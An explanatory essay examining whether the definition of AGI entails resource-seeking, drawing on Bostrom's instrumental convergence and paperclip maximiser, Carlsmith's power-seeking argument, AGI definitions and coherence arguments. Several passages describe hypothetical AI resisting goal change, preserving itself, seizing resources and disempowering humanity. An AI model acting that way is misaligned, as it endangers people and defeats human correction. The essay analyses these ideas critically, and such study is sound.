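# Does the definition of artificial general intelligence entail that it will seek resources?

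## The question and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Writers on its dangers often pair it with instrumental convergence, the thesis that many agents with very different goals would find it useful to gain resources, stay in operation and keep their options open. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The best-known illustration of the thesis is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that consumes the Earth because its only aim is to make paperclips.

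The definition of AGI concerns what a system can do, while instrumental convergence concerns what agents want and pursue. It is easy to move from one to the other without specifying which of three claims is meant. The first is that anything that meets the definition must seek resources, simply because of what the definition means. The second is that such systems would usually seek resources unless somebody took steps to prevent it. The third is that they would do so only if they had certain kinds of goals and pursued them in certain ways. If resource-seeking followed from the definition, the only way to avoid it would be not to build AGI. If it depends on further facts about goals and motivation, engineers might be able to change those facts, or at least check them.

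### Final goals and instrumental goals

A woman wants to see her brother in another city, so she buys a train ticket. Seeing her brother is roughly a final goal, something she values for its own sake. Buying the ticket is an instrumental goal, something she values only because it helps her achieve another goal. If her brother turned up at her door, she would no longer need the ticket.

Almost everyone has some instrumental goals in common. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to do it, but not doing it brings trouble that gets in the way of most other things a person might care about. A devoted parent and a devoted stamp collector both have reason to file, and both have reason to want money.

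The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people value staying alive for its own sake and also need to be alive to do anything else. Bostrom points out that an artificial agent might place no final value on its own survival and still have an instrumental reason to survive if its goal extends some way into the future.

The term "final goal" is loose. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book on the subject, says that the book never seems to define it, and suggests that a final goal is one to which the agent tailors everything else it does. Few people have such a goal. Bostrom agrees, saying in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* that humans have no particular goal from which all their other objectives follow. An agent whose other goals all serve one final goal is therefore only one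 possible kind of agent.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's 2012 statement of the thesis starts from the claim that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals" and in a wide range of situations. Bostrom infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The paper discusses five candidates: self-preservation, protecting one's present final goals from change, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. Bostrom includes resources on the grounds that matter, energy and computing time can be used in almost any project.

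Bostrom limits his thesis to "a wide range" of goals and "many" agents. In the looser sentence that introduces it he goes as far as "almost any", but he never writes "all", and he gives exceptions. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain because it has less need for complex information processing. Better cognition is useful to a great many creatures in a great many situations, but once the sea squirt has settled, the benefit no longer justifies the resources required. An agent that can call on reliable expert advice may likewise have little use for knowledge of its own.

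The thesis also concerns only agents with final goals, so it does not apply to a system that has none, however capable that system is.

### The paperclip maximiser

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) tells the paperclip story in two short passages. The first is part of a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. To show that a machine's motives need not resemble a human's, Bostrom describes two superintelligences and treats both as possible. One has serving humanity as its highest goal and has no desire to revolt. The other has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and would resist any attempt to change that goal. The second passage describes how the paperclip case might come about. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then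 more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom defines superintelligence in that paper only by performance, as an intellect that vastly outdoes the best human brains in practically every field. He later makes a separate claim about agency, that a general superintelligence would be able to take the initiative and make its own plans, and so may be better thought of as an autonomous agent than as a tool. The paperclip example comes after that, and it depends on a mistake by the programmers.

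The 2003 passages do not spell out why a paperclip maker would be dangerous to people. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) quotes a fuller explanation from Bostrom. The machine would have a reason to get rid of humans because they might threaten it. It would also seek as many resources as possible to turn into paperclips, including the atoms in human bodies. This is an example of instrumental convergence.

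Bostrom meant all this as an illustration, not a forecast. He described the 2003 paper as a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. He told Ford that the paperclip machine was "a cartoon example" standing in for a wider class of failures, in which people ask a system for one thing, are pleased with it for a while, and then find that it has gone in a direction they cannot control. Almost any other goal would serve as well as paperclips, he said, if one considers what it would mean for that goal to be "truly maximized". The example depends heavily on that condition, because a machine that wanted only a decent supply of paperclips would behave much less dramatically. In 2026 Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* reported that Bostrom calls himself a "fretful optimist", who thinks that advanced AI could go badly wrong but that the benefits may justify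 the gamble.

People disagree somewhat about the lesson of the tale. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend), traces the idea to conversations around 2003 between Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk. According to the entry, many readers imagine that somebody gave the machine a poor instruction, to make paperclips. The entry says the tale was meant to describe a different failure, where people try to give the machine some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to them. In both readings, the machine has a final goal before it starts causing trouble.

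The entry also describes a paperclip maximiser with roughly human intelligence, which popular retellings tend to leave out. It might just collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or begin to manufacture them. This machine could already count as AGI, because the usual definition does not require abilities far beyond the human level, such as those of the maximiser that dismantles planets.

### The orthogonality thesis

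Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He is replying to the many people who feel that the story contradicts itself, because a mind brilliant enough to rebuild a planet would surely notice that paperclips are a stupid thing to live for. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and final goals are the other, there is a possible agent at more or less every point.

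The reply depends on a narrow sense of "intelligence". Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and one can look for good means to any end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. This may make him irrational, but he could still be good at planning, which is the kind of ability Bostrom means. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, which compares the thesis with David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence" because it has fewer connotations.

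The "almost" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motives, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also notes that the thesis concerns logical possibility. It doesn't establish how hard it would be to build a superintelligence with a particular goal, which goals real systems are likely to have, or whether every highly capable system has a final goal.

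Orthogonality makes it hard to predict what an advanced machine would do, since knowing that it is intelligent reveals almost nothing about its final goals. Bostrom sees three ways around this. One could know what goal its designers successfully built in, or, if the machine were a digital copy of a human brain, what the original person wanted. The third way is instrumental convergence, the only one meant to allow predictions about a machine whose final goals are unknown. This is why the two theses are so often presented together. Orthogonality alone implies only that the paperclip machine is possible, while convergence is meant to explain why a machine with a quite different goal might behave in much the same way.

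### What entailment demands

One claim entails another if the second is true in every possible case where the first is. For example, being a widow entails having been married, but being strong does not entail being violent, since one strong person who isn't violent is enough to disprove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* applies this contrast to arguments, distinguishing deductively valid ones, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, from inductively valid ones, in which true premises only make the conclusion very likely.

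There are weaker ways in which strength and violence might go together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A strong man may have an *incentive* to be violent, because he could take what he liked from his neighbours. The incentive depends on what he stands to gain, so he can have it even if he is never violent. To refute the claim that he has it, one would have to show that he wouldn't gain from violence.

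Somebody might claim instead that strong people have a *default tendency* to violence, meaning that they will be violent unless something, such as upbringing or the police, prevents it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had this sort of link in mind when he wrote of AI "drives". Bostrom quotes his definition of them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The gentle weightlifter doesn't refute this claim, since he may have been well brought up, but finding many strong people who stayed peaceful with nothing to restrain them would count against it.

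Finally, a researcher might count the fights in one prison and find that the strongest inmates start most of them. This is an *observed regularity*. It is solid evidence about those inmates, but it doesn't explain their behaviour, and it may not hold in a gym.

The same distinctions apply to AGI. A coherent description of a single system that meets the definition but does not seek resources would refute the claim that AGI entails resource-seeking, even if nobody knew how to build that system. AGI systems might still tend to seek resources by default, and a strong tendency could be bad enough. No number of recorded cases in which AI systems grabbed resources would establish an entailment, just as a thousand violent strong people would not show that strength entails violence. Entailment also depends on how AGI is defined. If the definition says that AGI pursues goals, then it has goals by definition,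 but published definitions differ on this.

### The chain of claims

To get from the definition of AGI to the paperclip catastrophe, several things have to be true of a system:

1. It has human-level ability across most or all cognitive tasks.
2. It has goals.
3. Resources would help it to achieve those goals.
4. It pursues resources.
5. It pursues them to a degree that, if it succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

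In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) names the last three steps and states them as general claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

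Bostrom's 2012 formulation combines the first two of these, linking them with the word "implying". Thorstad separates them because Goal Realization is about what would serve a goal, whereas Goal Pursuit is about what an agent will do. He gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He pursues it to some extent, since he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it. Hardly anyone, he adds, seeks control over all of humanity.

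Thorstad criticises a well-known argument for AI risk by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI systems, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. He also holds that it will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (misaligned systems are, roughly, those whose goals or behaviour people did not intend or would not want). According to the argument, some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, this will scale until humanity is fully disempowered, and that will be an existential catastrophe. Because the first premise already specifies that the systems are agentic, and the premise about power-seeking covers only some misaligned systems, Carlsmith's argument could succeed even if AGI entailed nothing about resources.

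Later sections test each step of the argument. How strong each step must be depends on the claim. An entailment requires every step to follow from the earlier ones in all possible cases, so a single exception disproves it. For a default tendency, each step need only be likely given the earlier ones, though the uncertainty accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has human-level ability and that each of the four remaining steps has a 90 per cent chance of holding if the previous ones do. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, which is well short of an entailment.

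## What published definitions of AGI say about goals

A system with human-level ability has no use for resources unless it has goals. If the definition of AGI included goals, the claim that AGI has them would not need a separate argument. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared the best-known definitions and found that the same system can count as AGI under one and fail under another, because they measure different things. Most of them list abilities and leave out goals. A few use the word "autonomous". One influential definition describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and it seems at first to offer the strongest support for the view that AGI would seek resources by definition.

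Early definitions of AGI already differed on whether it must be autonomous. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the term first appeared in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, about systems that rival or surpass the human brain and are "usable in essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as well as the ability to solve varied problems and to learn to solve new ones. Gubrud's definition would fit a highly capable tool, whereas Goertzel's requires a system that governs itself to some degree but doesn't specify what goals it would pursue.

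### Definitions that list abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures this by testing ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI.

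"A Definition of AGI" includes goals only through planning, a reasoning skill worth 1 per cent of the total score. The sample question asks for a fourteen-day itinerary through London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, given which cities have direct flights between them and a friend to meet in Bucharest towards the end. The system only has to work out dates for a trip the traveller already wants. The memory tests come closest to requiring initiative, because a system must remember a user's preferences and apply them "consistently and unprompted over time", but the preferences are still the user's. A system could earn full marks while doing nothing between tasks.

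The AGI scale that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025 has no item for a model's goals. The language model GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on it and its successor, GPT-5, scored 57 per cent, with the increase coming mostly from reasoning, mathematics, hearing, vision, and reading and writing. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 per cent unlikely within a year. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

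"A Definition of AGI" lists several strategically important kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI. One is "Self-Sustaining AI", which can "autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence". If every AGI had these powers by definition, self-sustaining AI could not arrive after AGI. This description also covers only what a system *can* do, and a system that can acquire resources might never try to. Steve Omohundro, who wrote about AI "drives", is one of the paper's more than thirty authors. His involvement is no contradiction, because someone can believe that a system with goals will tend to seek resources and also believe that a system can be an AGI without having goals.

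The framework that Burnell and colleagues drew up at Google DeepMind comes closer to including goals. It also has ten parts, though different ones, and it compares a system with a sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. One part, "executive functions", includes the ability to set goals and keep to them. A system could have this ability and still set no goals until somebody asks it to. Similarly, the framework lists deception and persuasion among the social skills, but few people would conclude that a system with all the listed abilities must be dishonest.

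Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's abilities from its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. They leave a full account of propensities to other research. Seeking resources is a propensity in this sense, separate from the ability to gather them. One might still doubt that a system could keep to a goal through a long and difficult test without in some sense having that goal, but that depends on how minds work, not on how a definition is worded.

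François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two people with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after an hour and the other after a month, Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent. Presgraves (2026) points out in *The Autonomous Agency Scale* that the ARC-AGI puzzles do not measure whether a system *chooses* to learn anything.

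In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the term AGI because they think humans are a poor model of generality. They note that Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player ever, yet it is not especially hard to write a program that plays much better. They would aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outdo humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans cannot. They sort existing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks must be. They do not consider what the system wants. Their own definition includes a value judgement in the word "important", but this most naturally means important to people.

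*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes, among its sample definitions, one by Gary Marcus that requires "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to a human's. Resourcefulness means managing well with whatever is available, which is nearly the opposite of always wanting more, though the word might mislead readers into thinking the definition involves seeking resources.

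### Definitions that mention autonomy

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word in this definition most likely to imply goals is "autonomous". OpenAI's 2026 principles put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but researchers still quote the Charter's definition.

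"Autonomous" can mean working without supervision or, in a stronger sense, acting on goals of one's own. A night nurse who works unsupervised, deciding whom to check on and when to call a doctor, is autonomous in the first sense, although the hospital decided what her job was. If she resigns to sail round the world, she is autonomous in the second. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) keeps these senses apart in its survey of how researchers use the word "agent". It defines autonomy as the capacity to operate without outside guidance, and treats the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives as a separate dimension.

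The Charter does not specify which sense of autonomy it means, but the rest of its definition is about work, and people mostly work for somebody else. Lassiter and Bent also quote OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is the nurse's kind of autonomy. OpenAI wrote that description years after the Charter, and about agents rather than AGI, so it is only a hint about what the Charter meant.

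Even if the Charter did mean that AGI has goals of its own, it would not follow that AGI seeks resources, because the wording leaves open what the goals are and how far the system would go to achieve them. A better argument for resource-seeking is that some economically valuable work consists of gathering resources. A fund manager's job, for example, is to make money, and a system that outperformed humans at that job would be very good at acquiring it. However, "most" work need not include this job, and the money would belong to the clients.

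Hendrycks and colleagues mention a news report that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Such a system would bring in resources for its owners, but it need not want them, just as the iPhone has generated billions without wanting anything. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example to object that a product can generate billions without being generally intelligent.

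*Levels of AGI*, a framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first presented in 2023, deals with autonomy much more explicitly. It grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for the higher levels. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

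Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Presgraves reads this scale as describing how people choose to use a system, not how far the system directs itself. A hospital might use one very capable program as a tool for looking up drug interactions and later let it run the pharmacy's ordering as an agent. Its level of performance would be the same in both cases. The framework allows for a superhuman AGI that people use only as a tool, so under this framework, being an AGI does not entail acting on goals of its own.

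Other definitions do not state clearly whether an AGI must set its own goals. Aguilera Briones grades definitions partly on this criterion. A definition can pass either by requiring autonomy or by stating that good performance in response to prompts is enough. It loses marks for leaving the question open, because someone assessing a system would not know whether to accept one that does brilliant work but only when asked. *Levels of AGI* gets the top mark. OpenAI's Charter and the definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Chollet get a middling mark, because a reader can infer some position on autonomy from them but they do not state it precisely. The popular idea that AGI is whatever beats humans at cognitive tasks gets the lowest mark. Aguilera Briones did all the marking alone, and another person might mark the definitions differently.

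Whether a definition of AGI includes goals affects what it entails. A system might handle any question or task as well as an educated adult and be idle the rest of the time. If it counts as AGI, then some AGI seeks nothing for itself, at least between tasks. Requiring AGI to start things on its own would exclude this system, but it would also add a condition to the definition. Any resource-seeking that followed would then follow from that condition, not from human-level ability alone.

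Presgraves has tried to measure this kind of initiative with the Autonomous Agency Scale. It gives each system two scores out of 5, one for when it is working on a user's task and one for when nobody is using it. To earn a high idle score, a system must still do something that comes from its own internal state after the tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event. Claude Code, a programming agent, scored 2.29 when busy and 0.57 when idle. ChatGPT scored 1.57 and 0.86. Schedules triggered everything that Claude Code and two similar task agents did while idle.

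Only one of the six systems, a companion program called Airi, passed the test. Presgraves built Airi and did all the rating, using public documentation and product behaviour as of May 2026 for the other five, so the scores are weak evidence. The test is more useful than the scores because it measures something that no ability score would. However, a low idle score does not show that a system never seeks resources, because a system that is idle between tasks may still acquire whatever resources it can during a task.

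### Intelligence as success in achieving goals

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence in terms of goals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they survey many definitions from psychology and AI and summarise them in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They meant this as a definition of machine intelligence in general, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that they proposed it as a basis for any test of AGI.

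They then turn the sentence into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins again and again, and the agent guesses how many will come up heads. It receives a dollar for each correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Almost any game, puzzle or job will fit this pattern if somebody decides what earns a reward. The agent's score is

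$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is just a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the odds of each possible action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and reward, sometimes with an element of chance.
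- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
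- $\sum$ means that one adds up the results for every environment in $E$, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose the shortest description of one environment is 10 bits long and another's is 13. The first gets a weight of 1/1,024 and the second a weight of 1/8,192. If an agent's expected reward is 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second, the first adds about 0.00078 to its score and the second about 0.00005. Simple environments count for more, and an agent needs to do well in a great many of them to score highly. A chess computer scores very low because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one.

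Legg and Hutter's definition has the agent aim for reward, but the agent doesn't decide what earns it. They write that the goal, in the broad sense, is "implicitly defined by the environment", so whoever designs the test also supplies the goal.

One of their examples is a playground slide. On each turn, an agent at the bottom can rest or climb. Resting on turn $k$ earns $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing earns nothing, but the agent slides down on the next turn, and sliding on turn $k$ earns $2^{-k}$. Over the first two turns, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or 3/64, while climbing and then sliding earns 1/4, or 16/64. The cleverer agent climbs, giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

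If sliding down earned nothing, only resting would be rewarded, and an agent could do no better than sit at the bottom of the slide for ever. A computer can simulate this version as easily as the original, so both belong to $E$. An agent with the highest possible score would climb in the original game and stay still in the new one, once it had worked out which game it was in. Legg and Hutter describe a more extreme case, an extremely complicated world in which the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is an optimal strategy.

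$E$ also contains environments in which reward depends on collecting something, such as food or money. An agent with a very high score must be good at collecting in many of those. The definition therefore comes closer to entailing resource-seeking than any list of abilities does, because a highly intelligent agent, as defined here, will gather resources where it has learned that doing so increases its reward. The definition does not imply that gathering resources increases reward in most environments, let alone all. Showing that would require the argument for instrumental convergence, a separate argument about which goals resources serve.

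*Measuring Intelligence through Games* points out that the same formula can be used with a smaller set of environments. The designer's choice of environments then affects which agents count as intelligent. For example, the formula would still work if the designer included only games that reward sitting still, but it would be a poor test of intelligence because the agents that sat still most reliably would score highest.

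Legg and Hutter include a goal in their definition so that there is something to measure, and they do not argue that an intelligent agent must have one. They accept that an agent might be intelligent, in an abstract sense, with no objective to apply its intelligence to, but they say that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, their earlier paper, makes the same point. Their formula also places no limits on what goes on inside the agent, so two machines that took the same actions would get the same score even if only one of them wanted the reward.

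The formula does not include computing power, one of the resources on Bostrom's list. Some of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected do mention limited resources. Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Under this definition, using resources efficiently counts toward intelligence, but having more of them does not. Legg and Hutter reject even the efficiency requirement because people don't normally judge how intelligent something is by how much it consumes. The highest-scoring agent under their formula, an ideal agent called AIXI, could not run on any computer because that would require computing $K(\mu)$ exactly, which no program can do. AIXI is assumed to have all the computation it needs, so it has no reason to acquire more.

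Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence can't be computed exactly, so nobody can use it directly to test a real system, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes. Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (2026) with Genewein, Franklin and colleagues. That paper places AGI at human level and treats "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum that extends far beyond it. A proof about AIXI, the formal model of Universal AI, would therefore not automatically apply to every AGI.

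Bostrom's narrow sense of "intelligence", as skill at finding means to ends, is similar but doesn't involve a test. This skill needs an end to work on but doesn't provide one. For example, a travel agent can find a customer the quickest route to a town that she herself has no wish to visit. The end can also be modest, such as keeping one room at a steady temperature until Friday.

The table below compares the definitions. The last column covers only their wording, so a real system that met a definition marked "no" might still tend to seek resources.

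| Definition | What it measures | Goals or autonomy in the wording | Does resource-seeking follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities | No goals; planning is a skill worth 1 per cent | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten mental faculties, compared with a sample of adults | Ability to set and keep goals; tendencies left out | No |
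| Chollet | How efficiently a system learns new skills | None | No |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Ability to learn to outdo humans at anything important | None | No |
| Goertzel's book | Solving varied problems and learning to solve new ones | "Autonomous self-control", to a reasonable degree | No |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | "Highly autonomous", with no explanation | No, even if "autonomous" means having goals, since it leaves open which goals |
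| Reported OpenAI and Microsoft threshold | $100 billion in profit | None | It must bring in money for its owners, but need not want any |
| *Levels of AGI* | Quality and range of performance | Autonomy on a separate scale, from tool to agent | No; even a superhuman system can be a tool |
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward across all computable environments, with simple ones counting for more | The agent's goal is reward, and the environment decides what earns it | Only where the environment rewards it |
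| Bostrom's "intelligence" | Skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends | Needs a goal to work on but provides none | No; it depends on the goal |

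## Whether mastering every cognitive task requires having goals

Most definitions of AGI don't mention goals, but an AGI might still need them if a system without goals could not do everything that people do. Similarly, the usual definition of an equilateral triangle mentions only its sides, but its angles must be equal too. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls it "a matter of debate, and not at all obvious" whether every system with enough cognitive ability must be an agent.

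### Ability and disposition

Some human cognitive work takes years. The head of a company, for example, has to raise money, hire people, compete for premises and keep going when a plan fails. If AGI matches people at every cognitive task, it can do all this, so it can acquire resources. A system could meet a definition that requires only "most" tasks without being able to do this, but if it could do nearly everything else, it could probably do this too.

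An ability is different from a disposition to use it, which Burnell and colleagues call a propensity. Suppose a teacher asks an AI system how to raise a million dollars to open a chain of bakeries. The system writes a plan as good as any expert's, including a list of investors, but the teacher decides to stay in teaching. The system does not call the investors. It could write an excellent plan for raising the money without having the goal of raising it.

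Running a chain of bakeries is much harder than writing a plan for one, because suppliers go bankrupt and staff leave. Suppose an AGI can do that too. While it is in charge, it will certainly seek money, because that is the job. The argument from ability therefore shows that an AGI will be good at gathering resources when people assign it that work, but not that it would gather them while translating a poem, or gather more than the bakeries needed.

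A better version of the argument concerns how a system gets the ability. Perhaps no system can learn to run a company just by reading about companies. It might need practice at long projects, with a reward for each success, and that practice might create habits, such as always securing a bigger budget than the task requires. This is plausible, but the habits would be a default tendency produced by the training method. A system that gained the same ability another way might not have them, and only studying trained systems can show how common they are.

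In practice, anyone who has a capable planner can turn it into an agent with little effort. Tarsney describes "language agents", in which a user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model writes a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and returns the results so that the model can revise it. The model isn't particularly agentic on its own. The bakery planner could become the bakery manager without getting any cleverer if somebody connected it to an email account and a bank account.

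Agency also comes in degrees. Besides autonomy and the pursuit of objectives, Lassiter and Bent grade systems on how they interact with their surroundings, how they learn, and how consistent their memory and intent stay over time. The manager needs a good deal of all five, while the planner needs much less. They also quote a definition from the AI company Anthropic, under which agents are systems whose language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A system can meet this definition by choosing how to pursue a goal that somebody else set.

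### The coherence argument

Omohundro and Yudkowsky offer a more theoretical reason to expect goals. They argue that a sufficiently competent system will behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, weights the numbers by how likely the outcomes are, and picks the option with the highest total. For example, it values a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, at 5, so it prefers that gamble to a certain outcome worth 4.

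Yudkowsky (2017) begins *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by asking why anyone, and an AI in particular, should make decisions this way just because textbooks recommend it. The usual answer is that an agent that doesn't can lose things it values and get nothing in return. The standard illustration is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) sets out in *Money-Pump Arguments* for circular preferences, as when a woman prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple.

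1. She starts with an apple. A trader offers her a quince for it, and she accepts, because she prefers quinces to apples.
2. The trader offers her a pear for the quince. She prefers pears to quinces, so she accepts again.
3. The trader offers to return the apple in exchange for the pear and one cent. She prefers apples to pears by more than a cent, so she pays.

She now has the apple she started with and is a cent poorer, and the trader can begin again.

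To get from the woman's fruit to expected utility takes a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between "lotteries", meaning options whose results may depend on chance. According to the theorem, one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
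- **Transitivity.** If it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If it strictly prefers X to Y, it still does so after somebody mixes the same third option into both. For any probability $p$ between 0 and 1, it prefers $pX + (1-p)Z$ to $pY + (1-p)Z$.
- **Continuity.** If it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

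The woman's preferences break transitivity, and the coherence argument generalises from her case. An agent that breaks any of the axioms is open to similar losses. A sufficiently advanced system will avoid them, so it will satisfy the axioms and act as an expected-utility maximiser. People who use the argument generally add that such a maximiser will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and will therefore want resources.

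### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, attacked the last of these steps in 2018. Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. It seems to have no goal at all, but there is a utility function that it maximises perfectly. Let $\pi$ be the rule that fixes its next twitch, given everything that has happened so far, and let $h$ be a complete history of the robot and its surroundings. Then define

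$$u_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot is certain to score 1 by following $\pi$, whatever the world does, and no other rule can score higher, so it is an expected-utility maximiser. The same construction works for any rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that it works even for an "agent" that does nothing.

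The twitching robot is not an AGI, so it doesn't by itself refute the claim that AGI entails resource-seeking. But the bakery planner can replace it in the argument. Let $\pi$ be the rule of answering every question as well as an expert would and otherwise doing nothing. A system that follows this rule maximises $u_\pi$ and satisfies all four axioms, yet never tries to acquire anything. So even if the coherence argument worked up to its last step, it would not rule out a highly capable system that does not seek resources.

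Many readers feel that this is a cheat, since nobody would normally say the robot wants to make exactly those twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts the logic but proposes a further test, that a system is goal-directed when a description of its goals predicts its behaviour more briefly than a description of its workings does. A strong chess program passes easily, because someone who knows only that it is trying to win can predict a good deal about the game, while its code is long and tells most people very little. The robot's utility function fails, because writing it down means writing down the whole rule for twitching. This seems to be a sensible way to tell real goals from trivial ones, but one has to apply it to each particular system, because the axioms don't guarantee that a system will pass.

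Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives probably the best defence of the coherence argument. Grace agrees that a coherent system without goals is logically possible, but replies that probabilities matter more, because coherence might make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without ruling out any. Grace also distinguishes behaviour that an onlooker could describe as coherent from behaviour that is coherent given the preferences that produce it.

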